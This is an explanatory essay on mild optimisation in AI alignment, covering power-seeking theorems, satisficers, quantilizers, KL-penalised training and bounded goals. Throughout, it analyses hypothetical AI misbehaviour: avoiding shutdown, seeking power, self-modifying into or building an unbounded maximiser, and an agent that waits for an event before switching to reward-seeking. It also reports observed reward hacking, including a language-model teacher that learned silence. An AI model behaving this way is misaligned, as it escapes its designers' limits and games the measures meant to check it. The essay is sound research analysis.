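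Many different goals require an AI to stay switched on and obtain resources, and random behaviour is very unlikely to achieve either. The argument doesn't apply to systems too weak to do these things. For example, an early game-playing algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no change to its rewards could make it go anywhere else. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be easier to retarget towards different goals, and therefore more likely to produce agents that seek power.

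### What counts as one plan?

The footnote about the boy assumes that every sequence of actions is equally likely, while the theorem about satisficers assumes that every outcome is equally likely. In the corridor example, suppose that all 100 outcomes pass the threshold and that one correct action is enough to reach the nearby outcome. A satisficer that chooses uniformly among the passing outcomes crosses the corridor 99% of the time. If it chooses uniformly among the passing action sequences, it crosses about once in two million choices, because far more sequences lead to the nearby outcome.

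A higher threshold can make the two counts agree. If the nearby outcome no longer meets the threshold, every passing sequence crosses the corridor, and every passing outcome requires crossing it. This is another reason the case against satisficing is strongest when the goal is so ambitious that only a powerful agent could reach it.

Even in a count of action sequences, the definition of an action can determine which kind of plan is more common. Suppose the boy's argument is a speech of 2,000 words, or about 12,000 keystrokes, and the program that builds the malign AI is 2,500 words and symbols, or 10,000 keystrokes. If each keystroke is an action, the program fixes 2,000 fewer steps than the speech, so it appears in vastly more plans. If each word or symbol is an action, the speech fixes 500 fewer steps and appears in vastly more plans than the program.

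The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar objection to counts of outcomes. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he considers an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, because a shut-down agent has no further options. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can move around freely and do things like count sheep, but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Similarly, in the fruit example, if someone divides cherries into 98 varieties and counts each as a separate outcome, the robot's average chance of picking a cherry rises from 33% to 98%.

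Thorstad sees two possible replies, each a problem for the theorem. One is to accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, which would provide an easy way to make them harmless. The other is that a sensible agent would value the sheep-counting states about equally because they are so similar, but this gives up the counting that made shutdown look unlikely. The second reply seems much more natural, but it means that a count of power-requiring outcomes should also merge those that differ only in ways nobody cares about, and it isn't clear how many would be left.

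Counting plans can't show whether harmful ones are common or rare without a reason to treat the items on one particular list as equally likely. Neither the footnote nor the theorem provides that reason, but none of this shows that harmful plans are rare.

### How a real actor would find its plans

Real planners don't draw from any of these lists uniformly. Turner said in the comments that he usually considers at most three plans, and that most of the selection happens earlier, when his habits of thought bring those plans to mind. He also thinks his errors in judging the plans he considers are fairly small, so he doesn't expect the optimizer's curse to kill him. The monkey's plans would be much less of a danger for a satisficing AI whose actor worked the same way, since it would hardly ever think of them.

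Turner's own work on the theorems gives an example of how a search can break the symmetry. Imagine a trillion possible actions, of which two lead to chocolate and the rest are split evenly between candy and a hug. Although the three outcomes seem interchangeable, a learner that tries a million actions at random has only about a 1 in 500,000 chance of finding the chocolate, so a large reward for chocolate makes almost no difference to what it learns. Similarly, a search might have almost no chance of finding a harmful plan that would pass the grader.

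However, a non-uniform search doesn't necessarily favour safe plans. Suppose each extra step that a plan has to specify makes an actor ten times less likely to think of it. The actor is then 10^20 times more likely to think of a plan that is 20 steps shorter, the same factor as in the uniform count. Turner and Baker's conclusion could therefore hold even if the search isn't uniform, provided that the actor tends to find short plans first and the shortest way to pass is harmful.

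Training could make things worse. If designers reward the actor for passing, it will learn to propose whatever passes most reliably, which may be a trick. The actor could then propose that same trick every time, so the number of such plans on any list wouldn't matter.

A commenter questioned whether facing adversarial proposals is hopeless, comparing the problem to charitable grantmaking. Grantmakers read many proposals, some written to exploit them, but nobody concludes that grantmaking is doomed. They try to get better at spotting bad proposals. Turner agreed that this makes sense in a world that already contains manipulative applicants. But he thought it would be foolish to design a charitable system from scratch and fill it with applicants who cared only about the funders' ratings and might one day be clever enough to write out the funders' reasoning as computer code.

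Turner would rather have an AI that cares about diamonds the way the other boy cares about working hard. When a commenter asked how to produce such a child, he admitted he didn't know how to do it perfectly, but suggested rewarding the child's hard work with sweets and praise and explaining what the rewards were for. Some people do grow up caring about hard work, so it is clearly possible for humans. Whether something similar would work for a superintelligent AI is a much harder question that can't be answered from the parable.

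### Does seeking power mean causing harm?

The theorem about satisficers is about power in a broad sense. An agent has power if it can reach many different outcomes, so Pac-Man seeks power just by avoiding a ghost. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that anyone will build AI systems that seek power over the world. They also note that the results aren't worrying if the AI shares human interests. For example, people might want a mapping robot to avoid being switched off by accident.

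Thorstad thinks this leaves a large gap in the argument. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that to show AI systems threaten humanity, someone would have to show that they are likely to seek power to a catastrophic degree, whereas the theorems show at most that agents tend to keep their options open. He cites another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, who doubts that disempowering humans would even keep an AI's options open, since it could leave the AI with fewer agents to interact with.

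The link from options to resources is also less secure than it once appeared. As one reader pointed out, Turner and colleagues claimed in an earlier version of the original paper to have proved that far-sighted optimal agents usually acquire resources, but in the current version they only conjecture it.

Thorstad's other main objection is to swapping utilities. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who prefers robbery, but that doesn't mean he came close to being that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of swaps that favour crime, but has almost no effect on the chance that he will commit a crime. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he makes the related objection that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build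 an AI, so they show at most that those people need to exercise some judgement.

This objection works well against averages over all possible utility functions, but less well against a satisficer that draws uniformly from its passing set, because there the number of bad options can matter directly. If the old lady's helper has a threshold of 0 and rates everything correctly, only helping her passes, and adding a thousand crimes to the list would change nothing. But suppose he mistakenly rates one crime in ten above 0. With 1,000 possible crimes, he would have about 100 criminal options and one good one, and a random choice would be criminal 99% of the time. The danger comes from many harmful options, a grader that passes some of them, and a uniform choice among the options that pass, so the argument doesn't require swapping utilities.

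Turner has become more critical of the theorems. When he announced the paper with Tadepalli, he still found the mathematics beautiful and thought it informative about agents that choose according to the outcomes they expect. But he considered the usual worries about utility maximisation subtly misguided, and felt that sharing the result might make them worse. He also said that both power-seeking papers treated reward as what a trained AI tries to obtain, though the later one did so less. In his view, reward is a signal that changes an AI during training, and the resulting AI may have quite different aims. He later wrote that mistaking reward for the AI's goal had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems.

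His regret is mainly about applying the theorems to AI systems that acquire their aims through training. An actor-and-grader system with a threshold chooses by rating because its designers built it that way, so the mistake about reward doesn't affect the mathematics of its choice. The uniform draw is still an assumption, though, and designers might be able to make the draw non-uniform by controlling where the plans come from.

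## The case for drawing plans from a trusted source

A system can take its candidate plans from a source that rarely proposes anything harmful, such as a model of what people would do. Choosing the best-rated of those plans makes harm more likely, but only by a factor that designers can calculate. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a decision rule on this fact in 2015 and called it the *quantilizer*.

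### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, which gives each plan a probability before the grader rates it. *New paper*, MIRI's summary of Taylor's work, suggests weighting each action by how likely a person is to take it. The designers also set a fraction q. The quantilizer ranks the plans by rating, takes plans from the top until their base probabilities add up to q, and draws one plan from this group in proportion to those probabilities.

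Here is an invented example with q = 10%:

| Plan | Base probability | Rating | Chance under the quantilizer | Chance under maximising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a diamond from a jeweller | 60% | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Buy a used press | 30% | 0.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Build a better press | 9% | 0.9 | 90% | 0% |
| Make glass copies | 1% | 1.0 | 10% | 100% |

The glass copies are ten times as likely as under the base distribution, and no plan can gain more than that. Write P(a) for the base probability of plan a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The top group has a total probability of q, so scaling it up to 100% means dividing each plan's probability by q. Plans outside the group get zero. Therefore Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every plan. If each plan has a hidden cost c(a) that is never negative, then

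Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of imitating the source. The proof doesn't use the grader's ratings, so this limit holds however badly the grader fails.

Taylor also proved that no other rule offers a better guarantee if designers know only the average harm from the source's plans. Suppose a rule makes one plan 50 times as likely as the source does. In the worst case, that plan accounts for all the harm, so the expected harm rises 50-fold. Designers who can accept at most a tenfold increase therefore can't let any plan become more than ten times as likely. Within that limit, they maximize the average rating by making the best-rated plans ten times as likely and dropping the rest, which is what a quantilizer with q = 10% does. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem a more important part of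 Taylor's work than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy.

The bound also helps with the worry that a satisficer might build a maximiser. If 1 in 100,000 of the plans people would propose involves building one, a quantilizer with q = 1% will choose such a plan at most 1 time in 1,000.

### A threshold on trusted plans is a quantilizer

Suppose a system draws plans independently from the base distribution P and executes the first one that passes a threshold. Let p be the chance that a single draw passes. The system executes a given passing plan a on the first draw with probability P(a), on the second with probability (1 − p)P(a), and so on. These probabilities add up to P(a)/p, so the system is a quantilizer with q = p.

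If b is the probability that a plan from the source is harmful, the harmful share is at most b/p. With b at one in a million, the limits are:

| Chance that a plan passes (p) | Harmful share is at most |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100%, so no guarantee |

The harmful share reaches the limit only if every harmful plan passes. That was the case in the earlier example with 100 good passing plans for each harmful one, so its 1-in-101 risk equals b/p. If the grader rejected 99 out of every 100 harmful plans, the risk would be about a hundredth as large. The formula also fits the example with botched plans, where roughly 1 plan in 1,000 was harmful and 1 in 900 passed, so the harmful share could be as high as about 91%.

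A designer who sets a threshold doesn't directly choose p, though. A harder task lowers p, which weakens the guarantee even if the threshold and the source stay the same. A quantilizer with a fixed q keeps its guarantee, but it still executes one of the least bad plans when none are good.

Designers who don't know p can instead limit the number of draws, as in the earlier worked example, and so limit the risk whatever the grader does.

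*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) also defines a quantilizing agent by a threshold. The agent sees the wrong reward in some "corrupt" states. It wanders until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward meets the threshold, and stays there. For example, if a robot sees inflated rewards in the shower but many other places also offer high rewards, it will probably settle in one of those other places.

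The paper sets the threshold at 1 minus the square root of the fraction of states that are corrupt. The threshold is 0.99 with one corrupt state in 10,000, and 0.9 with one in 100. It is lower when more states are corrupt because a lower threshold lets more states pass, which makes the corrupt ones a smaller share of those that pass.

### Plans that share the top mark

A bounded-output grader may give its top mark to more plans than the quantilizer samples from. Suppose these plans have a total base probability of 2%, and the designers set q = 0.1%. The quantilizer samples from only a twentieth of the tied group, and the ratings can't determine which twentieth. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, follows Taylor in allowing any order among tied plans. The bound still holds, but it only limits the risk to 1,000 times the base risk. The actual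 risk could be that high if the system happens to put short plans first and the harmful ones are short.

Turner and Tadepalli's definition shares the probability among tied plans in proportion to their base probabilities. In this example, the system then draws from the whole 2%, and the factor falls to 50. The average rating is no lower because all these plans have the top rating, so making q smaller than the tied group does not raise it.

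If q is larger than the tied group, the quantilizer sometimes chooses lower-rated plans too. With q = 5%, it would choose a top-mark plan only 40% of the time. A system with its threshold at the top mark would keep drawing until it found a top-mark plan.

### Where the trusted plans come from

If the base distribution is uniform over all possible plans, the bound still holds but may be useless, because most of those plans could be harmful. People seem a better source, since they rarely propose catastrophes, but a very accurate model of a person might give a single action a probability of, say, 99.9%. A quantilizer with q = 10% would then take some other action at most 1% of the time, so the ratings would have little effect on what it does.

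One reply is that people often fail to choose a plan because they didn't think of it, not because they rejected it. A model could predict what someone would do after reading the options in a different order, thinking of a random word or sitting in a slightly warmer room. These variations would produce a wider range of human plans, but they can make the plans worse. For instance, someone in a warmer room might give worse advice on whether to wear a jacket.

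The source must also be safe for the task. A person's ordinary suggestions may be harmless because that person can't carry out anything very ambitious, but the same suggestions could have quite different effects when a much more capable system executes them. If people already exploit the measure that the grader uses, a quantilizer will favour the people who do it best.

Checking the source is hard when harm is rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one plan in a million is harmful, designers would need to examine about three million independently drawn plans and find none harmful. They would also have to recognise harmful plans, which is the grader's original problem, although they could spend far longer on each plan than the grader could.

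### Is there a suitable fraction?

Turner and Baker doubt that a suitable q exists. It would have to be large enough to keep the risk acceptable, but small enough that most plans in the top group accomplish the task.

Suppose the source proposes a harmful plan once in a million times, and the designers accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of getting one. They then need a q of at least 0.1%. That is enough if one human proposal in 500 would work and the grader ranks those proposals at the top. But if only one in a billion would cure a particular cancer, a quantilizer with q = 0.1% will find a cure at most once in a million attempts. Lowering q to one in a billion would let it find the cures, but the upper bound on the chance of a harmful plan would then be 100%.

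Their doubt therefore seems justified for goals far beyond what people can do, but not for everyday tasks. A better source, such as experts with months to write each proposal, could widen the range of suitable fractions. A grader that rejects many harmful plans would also make the real risk smaller than the bound, though designers would need separate evidence of how many it rejects.

Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), a post on LessWrong, connects the choice of q with the accuracy of the grader. Let ε be the average size of the grader's error over plans drawn from the source. An error's size can't be negative, so Taylor's bound applies to it as if it were a cost. The quantilizer's average error is at most ε/q, which gives

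average true value ≥ average rating − ε/q.

Suppose the source's plans have normally distributed ratings with an average of 100 diamonds and a standard deviation of 10. If the average error is 0.1 diamonds, the guarantee depends on q as follows:

| q | Average rating of chosen plan | Largest possible average error | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100.0 | 0.1 | 99.9 |
| 10% | 117.5 | 1 | 116.5 |
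| 2.5% | 123.4 | 4 | 119.4 |
| 1% | 126.7 | 10 | 116.7 |
| 0.1% | 133.7 | 100 | 33.7 |

The guarantee is best when q is about 2.5%. Designers can thus calculate q instead of choosing it by intuition, and as the grader improves, they can select more strongly without allowing a larger average error.

The "value target" in Gillen's title is the range of graders that would be good enough. That range is much larger for a quantilizer, which needs a grader that is accurate on average over the source's plans, than for a maximiser, which needs one without serious mistakes anywhere, even on plans the source would almost never propose. Designers can also check average accuracy by testing the grader on a random sample of the source's plans.

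Taylor's rule keeps the highest-rated plans, although they are the most suspect. Keeping them is the best choice if designers know only the average error. If they know that the grader gets worse especially quickly as plans become unusual, it can be better to discard the highest-rated plans too.

### Many choices in a row

According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The damage depends on whether each choice is harmful by itself or only in combination with others.

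Suppose a quantilizer makes ten decisions, each with q = 10%. If each decision causes its own harm, the total expected harm is at most ten times what the source would have caused. But suppose each decision includes an unusual option that the source takes 10% of the time, and a disaster happens only if that option is taken all ten times. The source would cause the disaster once in ten billion runs on average. If the unusual option always has the highest rating, the quantilizer takes it every time and is certain to cause the disaster.

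Drawing whole plans avoids this. With q = 10% for the complete sequence, the disaster happens at most once in a billion runs. But the source has to propose good complete plans, which gets harder as the plans get longer. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) offers another approach for problems with a finite number of situations, where an unknown penalty accumulates as the agent acts. Kosoy gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and concludes that quantilizing isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

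Risk accumulates across plans, even when they are independent. If each plan has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being harmful, a system that executes 10,000 independent plans has a 63% chance of at least one harmful outcome. Designers therefore need to decide how much risk they will accept over the system's whole life, not only for each plan.

### When hidden benefits break the guarantee

Taylor's proof requires costs to be non-negative. To see what happens without that condition, Carey divides an action's true value into the known reward and a hidden remainder. The remainder can be bad for some actions, as long as it averages at least −k over the source's actions.

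If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer loses at most k/q on average. If it can be as high as c, the possible loss grows to

k/q + c(1 − q)/q.

With k = 1 and q = 10%, the limit is 10 without hidden benefits and 55 if those benefits can be as large as 5. The limit rises because the source's hidden benefits may have offset larger costs in its average, and a quantilizer can lose the benefits while keeping the costs.

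If hidden benefits and costs have no upper limit, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a source proposes two actions equally often. One has a hidden benefit of a million and the other a hidden cost of a million, so the average is zero. If the harmful action is rated slightly higher, a quantilizer with q = 50% always chooses it. The example works with any larger number. Carey proves that in this setting only exact imitation of the source has a guaranteed minimum.

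This is a realistic problem for actions with large, unpredictable consequences, where huge benefits and huge costs might balance out in the source's average. It doesn't affect the b/p limit, because the probability of harm can't be negative. But that limit covers only how often harm occurs, not how bad the harm is or whether the quantilizer has stopped producing rare benefits that the source used to provide.

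Carey also considers the opposite case, where hidden costs have a limit but hidden benefits don't. In that case, either maximising or imitation gives a better guarantee than any quantilizer in between.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in 2019 on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading rewards:

- In Mountain Car, the real aim was to drive to a finish line quickly, but the reward was for being far to the right. The maximising agent stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing.
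- In Hopper, the aim was to move forward for as long as possible, but the reward was for leaning forward. The maximising agent leaned forward and fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the reward was the game score, but Carey subtracted points from the true score for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The maximising agent trapped it there.

Carey ranked human games of Mountain Car (901 games), Hopper (3,835) and Video Pinball (380) by the misleading reward, and trained neural networks to imitate the top fraction for each task. Carey compared these networks with networks that imitated all the human games and with agents that maximised the misleading reward, using five training runs for each method.

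The quantilizers beat the maximising agents on all three tasks. On Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 1% also did much better than plain imitation, but larger fractions brought little improvement. On Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. These results are weaker than the abstract's claim that quantilizers outperformed the baselines.

The theory didn't predict the pattern either. Only Video Pinball met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee, yet the quantilizers had their clearest success on Hopper. The small number of games may explain part of this. The top 1% is about 38 games for Hopper but only about four for Video Pinball, which is very little for a neural network to learn from. The experiments show that imitating well-rated human behaviour can avoid some crude forms of reward exploitation, but they are a poor test of the bound, which assumes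 that the system draws from exactly the right distribution.

### A quantilizer as an optimiser with few bits

LessWrong user itaibn0 argued in 2021 that a quantilizer is practically the same as a perfect optimiser that can output only about log2(1/q) bits. That is about 6.6 bits for q = 1% and 20 bits for q = one in a million.

In a long numbered list of plans drawn at random from the base distribution, a plan from the top group will probably appear within the first few hundred entries when q = 1%. Nine bits are enough to number 512 entries, so an optimiser with about nine bits can specify that plan by its number and do about as well as the quantilizer.

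The reverse argument assumes that the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions. The best plan that fits into n bits then has a base probability of at least 1 in 2^n, up to a constant factor. A quantilizer with q near that value does at least as well as the n-bit optimiser. itaibn0 considered quantilizers a failure because MIRI's researchers already doubted that restricting an AI's input and output would make it safe.

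The comparison is useful, but it doesn't justify that conclusion for moderate values of q. A choice among 100 human proposals carries less information than a single typed character, and it is hard to see how a system could take over the world with that alone. The constant factor also matters, because if the two systems match only after one gets 20 extra bits, the comparison reveals very little about a quantilizer with 6.6 bits.

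The objection is stronger for very small q. A program that builds a dangerous AI might be quite short, and a base distribution that favours short programs would then propose it fairly often. People wouldn't propose it that often, so this argument doesn't apply to a truly human source, but it could apply to a machine that has learned to predict people.

### Language models as the source

A language model trained to predict human text seems like a convenient base distribution because it can keep writing plans until one passes a grader. The commenter on quantilizers mentioned above suggests best of n as a simpler approximation. Both methods start from the model's own rate of harmful plans, which may differ from the rate among trustworthy people, partly because the training text includes the work of liars and criminals.

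Developers more often change the model through *reinforcement learning*, which makes highly rated answers more likely, combined with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty uses the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of how much more likely the new model's answers are than they were under the original. As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains, the ideal result of this training is

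new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(R/β),

where R is the answer's rating and β is the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula and describes it as keeping the original model's preferences while tilting them towards higher ratings.

With an open-ended grader and β = 10, the odds of a fake plan rated 1,000 over an honest plan rated 140 rise by a factor of about 2 × 10^37. But if the grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, all passing answers gain by the same factor, so they keep their original odds relative to each other. With p = 1% and β = 0.1, the new model gives a passing answer 99.6% of the time. As β approaches zero, the ideal model becomes the quantilizer with q = p. A bounded-output grader therefore turns a common training method into an approximate quantilizer,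 although real training may not reach the ideal result.

Outside this special case, a KL limit gives weaker protection than a quantilizer. A quantilizer with q = 1/22,026 is 10 nats (the natural unit of KL divergence) from its source. If the source takes an action with a probability of one in 100 million, the quantilizer can take it at most 0.02% of the time. A system with a 10-nat limit could take that action half the time and otherwise imitate the source, because this uses about 8.5 nats.

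### What a predictive model fails to rule out

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that a KL limit can fail even when the people the model imitates would never do anything dangerous. The proof uses an ideal predictor that considers every computer program as a possible explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight.

For any program that describes the people well, the predictor must also give some weight to a second program that behaves identically until some event first occurs, and then seeks the highest possible reward. Data from before the event fits both programs equally well, so it can't separate them. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it still has about a millionth of the first one's weight. A reinforcement learning agent can therefore wait for the event and then switch to reward-seeking, with a KL divergence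 from the predictor of at most about 20 bits. More data helps only by making simple new events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

The problem affects quantilizers too, but less severely. The predictor might assign a probability of one in a million to a catastrophic plan that no person would ever propose. That is the value of b in the earlier table, so a quantilizer with q = 1% would choose the plan at most once in 10,000 times. But designers must measure b in the predictor itself, ideally in unfamiliar situations, where its predictions of what people would do are least certain.

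Cohen and colleagues also trained an agent based on Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher in a chat, and a second program rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing back, which reliably earned the neutral score.

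With a limit of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent used much of its allowance early on to switch to silence, and staying silent then used very little more. With 10 nats, it switched to silence only part of the time. Under a 10-nat limit, the agent should not be able to do something nearly every time if the original model gives it a probability much lower than 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher would keep answering with silence in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations. They infer that the agent moved much further from human behaviour than from the model of it.

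Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared pairs of conversations and preferred the original model to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. In longer conversations, silence was about as frequent as in shorter ones for the 10-nat agent and more frequent for the 20-nat agent, so a limit that looks small per word can still allow a large change overall.

The agent's behaviour was useless rather than dangerous, and the experiment used a KL limit, not a quantilizer. It also didn't test the claim that plans with nearly the maximum reward tend to be simple. But it does show that keeping an agent close to a model of people can still allow simple behaviour that people would hardly ever choose, and that training can find this behaviour.

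Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious source. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of human behaviour assigns to it, rather than the average. If one of the explanations is correct, the source never makes an action more likely than the people do, so an action they would never take gets a probability of zero. The probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. Under the theory's assumptions, these requests become rare over time. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this source, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to substitute a small group of models where mistakes could be catastrophic.

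## The case for limiting the goal instead of the rating

A quantilizer restricts how a system selects plans, but its goal can stay open-ended, so that more diamonds are always better. Some researchers would rather limit the goal itself. An AI whose goal is exactly 100 diamonds, or one pink car, should have no use for a second mine or a second car. But it is surprisingly hard to write that limit so that a capable agent won't get around it while pursuing the goal.

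### Chasing certainty

A ceiling on utility, the obvious limit, does not work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, explains why in *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment. In his example, an AI has the task of painting one car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so further pink cars add nothing. But an agent that maximises expected utility still ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance.

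Suppose the first coat of paint has a 10% chance of failing, and each check and repair removes nine tenths of the remaining risk. The chance of failure drops to 1%, then 0.1%, but never reaches zero. The twentieth check raises expected utility by less than 10^−20, and the agent still performs it because it values nothing else that the check might use up. More generally, Yudkowsky argues that if every option has a slightly better alternative that takes one more erg (a tiny unit of energy), the agent will use all the energy it can reach. It might paint every other car too, in case it is mistaken about the first one.

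Penalizing the agent for effort gives it a reason to stop. If each check carries a penalty of 0.001 utility and the third check would gain only 0.0009, the agent stops after two. But the agent then also tries to minimize its measured effort, and may find kinds of effort that the measure leaves out. Yudkowsky has a similar worry that an AI trying to reduce its side effects to zero would tend to exploit even a subtle flaw in how they are measured, much as an agent can exploit a fault in a grader.

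### A rule that permits mild behaviour

Yudkowsky's fix is to let the AI carry out any policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) with an expected utility of at least 0.95. The AI then has no reason to prefer an expected utility of 0.9999 to one of 0.999. If painting the car and stopping has a 97% chance of success, that policy is acceptable.

But the rule also accepts a policy that turns galaxies into pink cars with a 99.999999% chance of success. It permits mild behaviour without excluding extreme behaviour, as does a threshold on ratings.

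An AI could arrive at an extreme policy through ordinary steps. Yudkowsky points out that at many stages of planning, taking the highest-ranked candidate is as easy as taking a random good one. An agent can also add optimisation to the world without building another full agent, since even a thermostat pushes part of its surroundings towards a particular temperature. And if the AI can rewrite itself, turning itself into a maximiser will probably meet the 0.95 threshold.

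### Would a satisficer become a maximiser?

Stuart Armstrong had made the argument about rewriting in 2011, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. In his example, a satisficer has a target of 9 expected paperclips, which a 90% chance of ten would meet. Putting a maximiser in charge generally yields at least as many expected paperclips as leaving a satisficer in charge, because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expectation. If a satisficer has a complicated strategy for reaching its target, it can therefore also reach the target by becoming a maximiser and leaving the strategy to its new self, which may be simpler for an AI that can easily modify itself.

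The argument shows that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to the agent, but not that the agent will choose it. A commenter asked why a satisficer that already expects enough paperclips wouldn't be satisfied to stay as it is. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser meets the target, whereas staying a satisficer may not. If staying the same always met the target, the agent would never get anything done.

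Another commenter, BruceyB, found a case where the agent has to switch. Sally the Satisficer, whose target is an expected 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, since they meet her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for the 10. Before the toss, her expectations are therefore

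- as a satisficer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5
- as a maximiser: ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

Only the switch meets her target, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser.

The example depends on a demanding target. No strategy in the game has an expected value above 9, so with a target of 9 Sally has to do as well as a maximiser. If her target were 8.5, she could meet it by staying a satisficer. Designers can therefore avoid forcing the switch to maximising by setting a target well below the best achievable result, although they need some idea of what that result is. Even with a lower target, the switch is still an acceptable action.

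Another reply was that Sally doesn't need to rewrite herself. She could choose a whole strategy before the toss, including "refuse the 9", and stick to it. An agent that follows *updateless decision theory* does this by picking the best overall strategy in advance and not reconsidering as events unfold. Armstrong took this to imply that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser. That seems too strong because, as one reader pointed out, the agent can still choose in its original way among strategies that meet the target. It has to imitate a maximiser only when no other strategy would meet the target.

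Some readers objected to Armstrong's definition instead. If Sally's utility stops rising at 9 paperclips, her expected utility is 8.5 whether or not she switches, so she has no reason to switch. But this version of Sally maximises a capped utility, so she would keep trying to make success more certain, like the car painter. Armstrong and the main objector ended up agreeing that a satisficer under Armstrong's definition tends to become a maximiser, and that one with a capped utility is already a maximiser.

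### Attempts to keep the agent satisfied

Perhaps the agent could also aim to *stay* satisfied. Armstrong tried to design such an agent and couldn't make it work. If the agent must never let its expected utility fall below the target, it can blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reaches the target, so that no new information arrives to lower its expectation.

One reader suggested giving the agent several targets, since maximising one quantity could ruin its chances of getting enough of another. Armstrong answered that several targets can be combined into one. If U₁ should exceed N₁ and U₂ should exceed N₂, the agent can use the smaller of U₁ − N₁ and U₂ − N₂ as a single utility and require its expectation to be above zero. This is stricter than requiring each quantity to exceed its target on average. Suppose a coin toss decides which quantity ends up 2 above its target and which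 ends up 1 below. Each quantity exceeds its target by 0.5 on average, but the smaller margin is always −1. The reader's underlying point still holds when the targets are combined. The more things they cover, the harder it should be to meet all of them while wrecking something that people left out.

A ban on self-modification wouldn't be enough, because a satisficer could build a separate maximiser to gather resources for it. The maximiser might keep gathering them after the satisficer had met its goal. Armstrong agreed with a commenter that it would be very tricky to write a rule against unleashing or becoming "a maximiser or something similar".

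### Consistent but not stable

Yudkowsky calls an agent *reflectively consistent* if it approves of its own way of making decisions, and *reflectively stable* if it also wouldn't accept a different one. According to Arbital, a satisficer is consistent but not stable, because it is willing to build another satisficer but may be just as willing to build a maximiser.

In a later post, *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, Armstrong says that satisficers aren't even consistent, because they sometimes prefer to become maximisers. Sally is an example if she decides one step at a time. If she chooses whole strategies instead, she is consistent because she no longer has to rewrite herself. She still isn't stable, since she would accept a maximiser as her replacement.

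Instability is serious because the agent has to become a maximiser only once. If a satisficer picks a new passing policy every day, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the policy involves becoming a maximiser, it has about a 97% chance of switching within ten years. The maximiser would then have no reason to switch back. Yudkowsky sees quantilizers as possible progress because a quantilizer isn't indifferent between staying as it is and rewriting itself as a maximiser.

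### Setting an upper limit

Another way to rule out the maximiser is to make its results unacceptable. Armstrong's *doubly bounded satisficer* has a utility function U and two limits, q and r, and acts to keep the expected value of U between them. In general it won't turn itself into a maximiser of U, because the expected value could then be above r. Here is how different targets would affect Sally:

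| Target for expected paperclips | Stay a satisficer (8.5) | Become a maximiser (9) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 9 | Not acceptable | Acceptable |
| At least 8.5 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Between 8.2 and 8.7 | Acceptable | Not acceptable |

The range has to apply to the expected number of paperclips, not the actual number. An agent that gets a utility of 1 for ending up with between 8 and 11 paperclips, and 0 otherwise, would maximise its chance of being in that range, so it might count its paperclips for ever to make sure. A range for the expected number doesn't give it that incentive.

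An upper limit on the goal can also screen out some of a grader's worst mistakes. If the target is between 90 and 110 diamonds, the system won't directly choose a plan that the grader wrongly rates at 1,000. A bounded-output grader would give that plan the same top rating as the good ones. Neither design catches a worthless plan that the grader wrongly rates at 100.

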